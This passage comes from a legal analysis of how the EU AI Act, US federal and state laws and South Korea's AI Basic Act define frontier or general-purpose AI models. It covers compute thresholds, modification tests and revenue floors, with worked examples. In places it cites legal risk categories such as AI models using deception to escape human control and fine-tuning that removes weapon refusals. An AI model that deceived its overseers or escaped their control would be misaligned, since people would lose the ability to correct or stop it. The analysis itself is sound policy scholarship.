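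The guidelines then describe several models that use 10^24 FLOP and pass the test but are still too narrow to be general-purpose. Besides speech transcription, the examples include reading text aloud, sharpening images, filling in missing parts of images, making sound effects and writing songs from lyrics. The song model passes because sung lyrics count as speech. The two image examples are puzzling because the European Commission treats both models as passing even though neither needs to turn text into an image. Neither model is general-purpose either way, but it is a bad sign that the Commission misapplied a two-part test in the document that introduced it.

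A model below 10^23 FLOP can also be general-purpose, as an exception, if it is unusually broad and capable. The Commission gives no example of such a model, so a developer with a very good model at 5 × 10^22 FLOP has nothing to compare it with. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025), a law firm's client alert, found the indicative criteria helpful but noted that the Commission had once again avoided giving an exhaustive list or method.

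### Who counts as the provider

Duties for a general-purpose model fall only on whoever places it on the EU market, and the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly. The phrase covers building a model into a chatbot or a phone app. It also covers using a model internally, if the use is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights in the EU.

Suppose a company outside the EU supplies a model to another company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The model's developer is its provider unless it clearly excluded the EU market. If it did, the company selling the product becomes the model's provider, even though it trained nothing. Under California's definition, a company that trained nothing could not be a frontier developer.

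Releasing a model as open source removes some of the lower tier's duties, such as writing technical documentation, but only if the model has no systemic risk. The provider must publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. It must also let anyone use, change and share the model without payment. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires separate permission once a product reaches a certain number of monthly users.

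### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if they at least equal those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A chess program therefore does not raise the threshold, even if it beats every chatbot at chess. On a literal reading, a more powerful model that a company is still using only for its own research does not raise it either, because Article 3(63) does not yet count it as a general-purpose model. This is fair to developers, who cannot compare their work with a model they have never seen, but the threshold can lag behind the most capable models that exist.

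Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale "across the value chain" (through the products and services built on the model). The impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples such as easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale disinformation.

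The same document attributes systemic risk to the most advanced models and to others with "an equivalent impact". That is broader than Article 3(65), which ties the risk to capabilities that only the most advanced models have. However, the broader reading is probably right, because Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model for its impact alone.

### Why 10^25 is sufficient but not necessary

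Article 51(1), as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 51*, puts a general-purpose model in the upper tier if it meets either of two conditions. Under point (a), the model has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Under point (b), the Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The 10^25 FLOP figure appears separately, in Article 51(2), as a reason to presume that a model meets point (a).

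A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP enters the upper tier unless the provider rebuts the presumption. A model below that threshold, such as one trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, also enters the upper tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission has confirmed that it can designate models on grounds such as their capabilities, number of users or access to tools. It can also change the threshold.

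If a model below the compute threshold enters the upper tier on capability alone, its provider has that tier's duties from the moment the model acquires those capabilities. Article 52(1) also appears to require the provider to notify the European Commission, because it applies to any model that meets point (a). But a footnote to the Commission's guidelines limits the duty to notify to models that cross 10^25 FLOP or result from a large enough modification of a model with high-impact capabilities. On this reading, the provider of a very efficient model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would have to manage its systemic risks but would not have to notify the Commission, so officials would have to discover the model themselves.

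### A model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The sample model from the first section has 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Assume that its developer trained it on a broad range of text and plans to sell access to it in the EU. The model generates language, and its training compute is 360 times the threshold in the Commission's test for the lower tier, so it is a general-purpose model. Its training compute is also 3.6 times the threshold in Article 51(2), so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

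The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to give notice within two weeks of when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known" that it will. With 10,000 H100 chips at 50% utilisation, the training run would pass 10^25 FLOP around day 24 of 84. But the Commission expects an estimate before the main run begins, so the two weeks start once that estimate shows the model will cross the threshold. The notice must state the training compute to two significant digits, here 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer reached that figure.

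With the notice, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. It can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but still poses no systemic risk. The European Commission has made the second argument difficult by refusing to consider safeguards. In its view, a model with strong safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control.

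The argument about capability looks more promising. The 30 or more models that Epoch AI placed above the threshold cannot all have matched the most advanced ones. The developer would submit test scores, or forecasts of them if training was unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises including details of the model's design, data, training methods and expected use of tools. It will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so exceeding it 3.6 times over would count against the developer, though less than exceeding it 30 times over.

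The developer must provide the evidence, and the European Commission will check whether the developer's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Article 52 requires only that the arguments be "sufficiently substantiated", so the word "manifestly" may make the presumption harder to rebut than it is under the Act.

The upper tier's duties continue to apply while the Commission considers a developer's arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, after sending a draft decision and hearing the developer, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The model then stays in the lower tier, and the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

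Article 52 gives a developer less opportunity to contest its model's classification after the model falls behind the frontier. The developer may present its arguments with the notification, but the reassessment procedure applies only to models that the Commission has designated. If a model was classified through the presumption, its developer could argue two years later that it no longer matches the most advanced models and so no longer meets Article 51(1)(a). However, Article 52 sets out no procedure for making that argument.

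### Designation

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises it. It can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice.

The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when it judges whether a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, an online copy, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the compute used in training, which officials can also infer from cost, time or energy consumption. DATUREX's *Annex XIII*, another copy, adds the kinds of input and output, the model's tested capabilities, its reach among businesses and its number of registered end users. The criterion on business reach contains a small rule that presumes a high impact on the market once a set number of registered business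 users in the EU have access to the model.

The criteria have no weights, and a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* calls for an "overall assessment" of them. Diver thought open-ended lists of this kind did little to clarify a standard. In an answer about AI agents, the European Commission suggested that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A fairly small model that operates other software well might therefore be a better candidate for designation than a larger one that only answers questions.

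A provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's page on the article, which shows the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, does not link to a list, so it is unconfirmed whether one exists. A list would help companies that modify other developers' models, because their own status can depend on whether the original model has systemic risk.

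### Which compute counts

For the upper tier, the European Commission counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes compute for the main training run, later fine-tuning on narrower data, and generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out compute spent on testing, on failed experiments, and on training a larger model that they then distilled into this one.

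For a model outside the upper tier, the total includes only compute that directly changed the model's parameters. One model can therefore have two totals, a smaller one for the tests at 10^23 FLOP and a larger one for the test at 10^25 FLOP.

The definition of a FLOP in Article 3(67) covers any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, which on a literal reading would include storing a number. But the Commission's formula for language models counts only the arithmetic, and developers and officials are unlikely to want to count anything else.

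### Modified models and the one-third test

If a provider develops its own model further, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. If a different company modifies the model, that company may become the provider of a new model. The Act's recitals accept that a modification can create a new model, but the Act has no test for when this happens. The Commission uses a standard, under which the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is a numerical threshold, under which the modifying company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

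The test is relative because training a large model takes more compute than training a small model on the same data. A fixed threshold would cover small changes to large models but not large changes to small ones. But a relative test also produces odd results. A third of the sample model's compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company could use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model without becoming a provider under this test, even though that much compute would put a new model in the upper tier.

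Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. A short training run that taught a model to stop refusing requests for help with weapons could make it much more dangerous while using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission's standard would seem to cover such a change, even though the change would fall below its compute threshold for modifications. The guidelines explicitly allow exceptions to the 10^23 test in both directions, but they have no similar passage for modifications. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the modification threshold today and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking.

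If a company modifying somebody else's model neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original used, it must use a substitute. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

Take a company that spends 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on modifying a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The original model is below 10^25, and the Commission has not designated it. If the company knows the original figure, the calculation is simple:

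(6 × 10^24) / 3 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The modification used a quarter of the original compute, which is below the one-third limit, so the company does not become a provider. If the company neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The modification used about 45 times that amount, so the company does become a provider. Its legal status can therefore depend on whether the original developer disclosed the compute figure.

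Becoming a provider would not be very burdensome in this case, because the documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data would have to cover only the modification. The new model would also stay below the 10^25 FLOP at which a model is presumed to belong to the upper tier. Its cumulative total, in which the European Commission includes the compute behind the original weights, would be 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the modification used more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the company would be a provider even if it knew how much compute the original model had used. If it used more than 4 × 10^24, the total would pass 10^25 and the company would also have to notify the Commission.

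The result for the smaller modification also depends on how accurate the original figure is. Within the Commission's 30% margin of error, a reported 6 × 10^24 FLOP could be as low as 4.2 × 10^24. A third of that is 1.4 × 10^24, which the company's modification would exceed.

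## How do United States laws define a frontier model?

Nearly every American attempt to define the most capable AI models uses the same number, 10^26 operations. Drafters have disagreed about which other criteria to include: a list of dangerous abilities, a comparison with other models, the cost of training, or the developer's revenue. Since 2023, they have replaced tests of ability with tests of cost or revenue. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, but Congress has not. Executive Order 14409, which a later section covers, uses a classified threshold.

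### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government if they were developing a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined that phrase twice, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes both definitions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

One of the tests in Executive Order 14110 was a broad standard. It covered models that were trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and worked across a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting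 software flaws, and using deception to escape human control.

Applying this definition would have taken a lot of judgement. Officials would have had to decide what counted as a high level of performance at designing a weapon, and how much work an "easy" modification could involve. Safeguards made no difference, so a model that refused to discuss weapons still met the definition if it had the underlying ability. The only numerical threshold, a minimum parameter count, was imprecise. It also excluded small models, so a model with 8 billion parameters fell outside the definition even if it could design a pathogen.

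The other definition was a rule. The order required the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department did so, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences such as DNA. For reporting purposes, this interim rule replaced the standard, so a developer did not have to report a model below the threshold even if it had every ability on the list.

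Models that work on DNA or proteins usually need far less computation than chatbots, which is presumably why the order set their threshold a thousand times lower. None of the later American texts kept the lower threshold. The state laws also cover only models with a wide range of uses, so none of them covers a protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations, which the order would have covered. The later texts do still count integer operations, so a developer cannot get below the American threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The AI Act, by contrast, counts only floating-point operations.

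### SB 1047: from "or" to "and"

California's SB 1047 started from the same number. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computation that one would reasonably expect it to perform at least as well on commonly used benchmarks as a 10^26 model of 2024.

The May text included the performance test because training methods improve, so developers need fewer operations to reach the same performance. If, for illustration, the number needed halved every year, a model trained in 2026 with 2.5 × 10^25 operations would match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, and by 2028 about 6 × 10^24 would be enough. The May text would have covered both later models, although both would be well below 10^26 operations.

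But the May text compared models with a fixed 2024 benchmark, while the EU compares each model with the most advanced current models. The May text would therefore have covered more and more models over time, including many far behind the frontier. It also depended on a benchmark score that might not exist. If no developer trained a 10^26 model in 2024, someone would have had to estimate how well one would have scored.

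Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version narrowed the definition by dropping the performance test, which had been an alternative way to qualify, and adding a cost test as an additional requirement. It covered a model only if training had used more than 10^26 operations and the computation had cost more than $100 million, at average cloud prices when training began.

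The Institute for Law & AI points out that the cost test made no immediate difference, because training above 10^26 already cost more than $100 million. The margin was not enormous, however. On the assumptions used earlier for Nvidia's H100 chip, the sum is:

10^26 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 2.0 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 56 million chip-hours

$100 million / 56 million chip-hours ≈ $1.78 per chip-hour

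The cost test excluded models only when the price was below $1.78 per chip-hour. At half that price, a developer could have used 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill covered its model. A faster chip at the same hourly price would have had a similar effect.

With the amendment, the drafters shifted from guarding against under-inclusion (missing powerful models that use little computation) in May to guarding against over-inclusion (covering cheap models that use a lot) in the final version. Each version addressed only one of these problems, and the final one could not cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

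The state agency's power to reset the compute threshold from 2027 would also have done little to widen the bill's coverage while prices stayed near $1.78 per chip-hour. At that price, training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations costs about $50 million, so the $100 million floor would have excluded the model even if the agency had lowered the threshold to that many operations. The agency could still have narrowed the bill's coverage by raising the threshold.

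The final text had a separate test for modified models. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Here the cost floor was much less restrictive, since it would have excluded a model at the compute threshold only if chips cost less than about 60 cents an hour.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a working group of experts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), an advisory from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

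SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the cost floor, but it reserves its stricter duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also replaced the separate fine-tuning test with a running total that, in the text reproduced by AGORA, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". (In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores.) A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage would reach the threshold alone.

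The running total is less clear when two companies contribute to it. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, and another downloads it and uses another 4 × 10^25 to improve it. The result appears to be a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to reach the threshold, and neither company has. On a literal reading, California would have a frontier model but no frontier developer, so nobody would have to carry out the duties. A court might avoid this by treating the second company as having used the computation behind the weights it downloaded.

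The same wording protects small companies. A company that slightly adjusts a downloaded model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations uses almost no computation itself, so it does not become a frontier developer. The EU's one-third test has a similar effect and also gives companies a rough threshold for how much modification is too much.

SB 53 does not mention the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The European Commission counts that computation unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 operations to generate data and 6 × 10^25 to train a model on it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 by the Commission's method. In California, the developer could argue that it had used only 6 × 10^25 to train the model.

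### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York enacted two different definitions within four months. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, came first. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, much as the final SB 1047 did. It also covered any model a developer produced by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

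The Act was the only American text among those discussed here to include distilled models explicitly. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, so the Act could have covered models trained with less than a twentieth of the main compute threshold. The original model had to meet the 10^26 and $100 million tests itself, so the Act did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model. The distilled model also had to be smaller than the original, with "similar or equivalent capabilities". That phrase added a standard to a fairly precise rule, because a distilled model usually loses some of the original's abilities and someone would have to decide how much loss was too much.

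The duties applied only to a "large developer", which had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. Anyone who trained a full-sized frontier model qualified automatically, since that model alone had cost that much. But a company that only distilled other companies' models could spend $40 million making a very capable copy and have no duties.

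Governor Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which was 19 March if counted from her signature, so the original definition seems to have been in force for about a week.

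The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's definitions of foundation model, frontier model and large frontier developer almost word for word. It drops the $100 million cost floor and the coverage of distilled models that were in New York's earlier text. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

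Some of these changes broaden the Act's coverage and others narrow it. Without the cost floor, the Act will continue to cover models above 10^26 operations however cheap they become. Removing the distillation test excludes small models distilled from larger ones. Narrow models are also excluded, because the new version applies only to foundation models, while the first applied to any AI model above the thresholds.

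The strict tier now depends on what a company earns instead of what it spends on training. A start-up that has spent $1 billion on computation but earns $100 million a year would have been a large developer under the first version, but is an ordinary frontier developer under the second. It must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. However, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers.

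The governor's complaint was about obligations, and the amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". But they made the definition of scope vaguer, because they require someone to decide whether a data set is broad, which the first version did not.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois chose the same approach. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which describes the law's scope as very similar to that of the California and New York laws. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, treats the 10^26 threshold for foundation models as common to all three states. The strict tier again starts at $500 million in annual revenue.

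Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law's disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, and its duties on risk frameworks and outside audits begin a year later. The other state laws don't require these audits, but they cover the same group of companies.

Copying California's definition lets a developer do one calculation and learn its status in three states. In Kaplow's terms, it also lowers the cost of making the rule, because a legislature that borrows a number does not have to fund the studies again. But Illinois and New York have also copied the gaps in California's definition, and if 10^26 is the wrong threshold, all three states share the error.

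### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 4 June 2026. Its definition of a frontier model closely follows the states'. The main change is that a company is a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The stricter tier starts at $500 million, as in the states.

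The floor would have exempted a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, however powerful its model. California law imposes at least the basic duties on such a laboratory. The draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the three frontier AI laws most. A laboratory below the floor might then have had no frontier duties under federal or state law.

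The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of the same framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the $50 million floor for ordinary frontier developers and sorts larger companies by revenue and spending. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

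Counting spending partly restores New York's original idea, since it can cover a company that is training enormous models before it earns much from them. But both conditions must be met, so a laboratory with no revenue still avoids the upper tiers however much it spends. The calculation is also harder than the states', because a company would have to work out which salaries, chips and security costs are "attributable" to AI development. Its status could change on the first day of any month.

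The bill's main threshold is misprinted as 10 times 26, or 260 operations, instead of 10^26. A court is unlikely to read it literally, but an error in a numerical rule can change its meaning completely, whereas a misprint in a standard such as "high-impact capabilities" would probably not.

The FRONTIER Act is not law. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its introduction. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved by House committees over the summer had reached the floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

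### Open terms inside the rules

The amended RAISE Act and both federal texts repeat the undefined phrases in SB 53's definition of a foundation model, such as "broad data set" and "designed for generality of output". A large robotics model trained on video, sensor readings and some text would be hard to classify under any of these definitions, because it is trained on several types of data that may all concern movement.

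"Designed for" also differs from the wording of the AI Act, which defines a general-purpose model as one that *displays* significant generality. The American phrase seems to depend partly on what the developer was trying to build. If a company designs a model to write software and later finds that it can do many other things, the company could argue in California, but not in the EU, that the definition doesn't cover the model.

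The laws also leave the term "modification" open, and they use it for two purposes. In SB 53, the computation used for "material modifications" counts towards the threshold, while releasing a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model requires a new public report. The statute defines neither phrase. A large frontier developer must explain in its risk framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to report, so to some extent it sets its own test. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they do not have to write a framework explaining how they identify them.

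The federal drafters' definition of "substantial modification" made the problem worse. Both federal texts define it as a significant change in how a model is *deployed* that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as publishing the model's weights or adding a new feature. That is a sensible trigger for another report, but both texts also use the phrase in the compute calculation, where it makes little sense because publishing weights requires no training. A new training method that is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning also might not count if it leaves deployment unchanged. The July bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write more detailed criteria, which might fix this.

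"Catastrophic risk" combines fixed numbers with several standards. In California, it means a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The June federal draft left out the words "single incident", which the July bill restored. Under the June draft, a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each might therefore have qualified, though they probably would not in California.

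These dangers closely resemble the ones in Executive Order 14110. In the order's broad definition, the ability to help with weapons was part of what made a model a dual-use foundation model. In the state laws, the dangers matter only after a model has passed 10^26 operations, when a large developer must set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how it will respond. Companies therefore make the initial judgement that the order would have given to officials. Since the statutes define catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, a model below 10^26 operations cannot pose one in the legal sense, even if it can help someone build a weapon.

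### The sample model

The sample model used 3.6 × 10^25 operations. We assume that it is a general language model that its developer trained from scratch. The last column gives its status under each text.

| Text | Which models | Money test | Status | Sample model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, broad definition | General models with tens of billions of parameters and strong performance at dangerous tasks | None | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Depends on its abilities |
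| Executive Order 14110, placeholder | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | As above | Not covered |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Above 10^26, or expected to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | None | Passed by the state Senate, later replaced | Depends on progress in training methods |
| SB 1047, final | Above 10^26, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 | Training cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Vetoed September 2024 | Not covered |
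| SB 53 (California) | Foundation models above 10^26, including later training | Revenue above $500 million for stricter duties | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not covered |
| RAISE Act (New York), original | Above 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Training cost above $100 million, or $5 million if distilled | Signed 19 December 2025, since replaced | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, amended | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Signed 27 March 2026, effective 1 January 2027 | Not covered |
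| SB 315 (Illinois) | Very similar to SB 53 | As SB 53 | Signed 6 July 2026, effective in stages from 1 January 2027 | Not covered |
| Great American AI Act | Much as SB 53 | Revenue above $50 million for any duties, $500 million for stricter ones | Draft of June 2026 | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Much as SB 53 | Revenue and AI spending, for the upper two tiers | Introduced 23 July 2026, not enacted | Not covered |

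With 400 billion parameters, the model is easily large enough for the executive order's broad definition, so its status under the order would depend on how well it performed at dangerous tasks. The threshold in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 is 2.8 times the computation used to train the model, so the bill would have covered the model once training methods were about 2.8 times as efficient as in 2024.

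The model's origin could also affect whether a law covers it. If the developer had used the same 3.6 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, the final SB 1047 would have covered the result. That much computation takes about 20 million chip-hours, or $40 million at $2 each, well above the $10 million floor. If the developer had distilled the model from a full-sized frontier model, the distilled model would also have been a frontier model under New York's original definition, but the developer would have had duties only if its total spending on frontier models exceeded $100 million. Under current state laws, neither fine-tuning nor distillation matters unless the running total of operations passes 10^26.

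Suppose the developer then adds 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, bringing the model's total to 1.06 × 10^26. All three state laws and both federal texts would then treat it as a frontier model, and the developer's duties would depend on its finances. Suppose also that the developer earned $40 million last year and $70 million over the past three years, and spent $1.2 billion on AI development in those three years. In California, it would be an ordinary frontier developer with the basic duties. The June draft would have exempted it. Under the July bill, it would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a risk framework and pay for an annual audit.

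## How do other countries draw the line?

### The OECD definition

Many AI laws begin with a definition written by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The version adopted in November 2023 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Under the definition, AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment.

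The EU's definition of an AI system, California's definition of an AI model and South Korea's definition of an AI system all follow this text closely. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) gives the Korean definition in English. That definition lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, but not content. The OECD's original 2019 definition, which predates the popular chatbots, lists the same three.

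Borrowing the definition saves a legislature work and lets a company reuse one legal analysis in several countries. The definition also describes what a system does without naming a technique, so a new training method is unlikely to make it obsolete.

The OECD definition of an AI system sets no minimum level of ability, size or autonomy. A spam filter infers whether an email is junk, so it counts as an AI system just as the most advanced chatbot does. A country that wants to single out the most powerful models therefore needs a further test.

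### South Korea: a number in a decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties on the developers of very large AI systems, but a presidential decree defines which systems qualify. The decree's three conditions are listed in BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a comment on draft regulations from a software-industry lobby whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. A system must have been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP in total, use the most advanced technology, and risk a broad and serious impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

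A system has to meet all three conditions, so the compute threshold can exclude a system but can't bring one under Article 32 by itself. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not covered, however dangerous it is, and one trained with 2 × 10^26 may not be covered either if it is no longer state of the art. The EU's threshold, by contrast, only creates a presumption that a model is covered, while California's alone determines whether a foundation model is covered, however outdated the model becomes.

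South Korea took its compute threshold from abroad. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the American threshold of 10^26 operations and the EU's 10^25, and explains that the ministry added risk factors to the number. An English version of the announcement mistakenly gives the threshold in operations "per second", and *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a lawyer's guide by Eichen, repeats the error. Reaching that speed would take about 100 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips running together.

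*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Act took effect, the government believed no existing model met the conditions. Months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that a handful of models were above 10^26. Either officials did not accept those estimates or they thought the models failed one of the other two conditions. Developers would want to know which, because the first explanation depends on training records and the second on the ministry's judgement. More powerful models have come out since, so the January assessment may no longer hold.

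#### What delegation gains and costs

Because the threshold is set by decree, the government can change it without a vote in the National Assembly. Such changes can be quick. The ministry published an amendment to the same decree, on other matters, on 21 May 2026 and planned to bring it into force on 21 July, as Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reported. California's Department of Technology has no comparable power to change that state's threshold.

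The drawback is that nobody can tell from the Act alone whom Article 32 covers. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary of the drafts, describes four layers: the Act, the decree, ministerial notices and non-binding guidelines. The government can also narrow the law a great deal through the layers below the Act. The Assembly voted for safety duties on powerful AI, and the ministry then wrote conditions that it believed no model met.

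In August 2026 the notice on safety duties was still a draft. It would count all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but would let a developer leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to performance. BSA objected that the notice does not define that phrase. A developer close to 10^26 could reach different totals depending on whether it counted, for example, a compute-heavy round of fine-tuning that raised test scores only slightly.

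The Korean draft avoids a problem in California's law, which may leave no company with duties when two companies' combined training takes a model past 10^26. The draft gives all the duties to a company that substantially modifies a system and so brings it within Article 32. BSA objects that this company would have to assess risks from the original training, which it may know very little about, while the original developer would have no duties. That is a fair objection to how the draft allocates duties, but having one responsible company seems better than having none.

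The draft notice does not define "substantial modification" either. The ministry's guidelines offer examples, which Eichen lists. One is retraining at least a third of the model's parameters, and others are fine-tuning that changes the model's risks and connecting the model to a system in a sensitive field. The first example resembles the EU's one-third test but measures parameters instead of computation, which makes an enormous difference. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning all of its parameters on 10 million tokens would use:

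6 × (4 × 10^11) × (10^7) = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is one five-millionth of the original computation, far below the EU's limit, but it changes every parameter. Some popular fine-tuning methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. A company using those methods would avoid the parameter test even if it changed the model's behaviour just as much.

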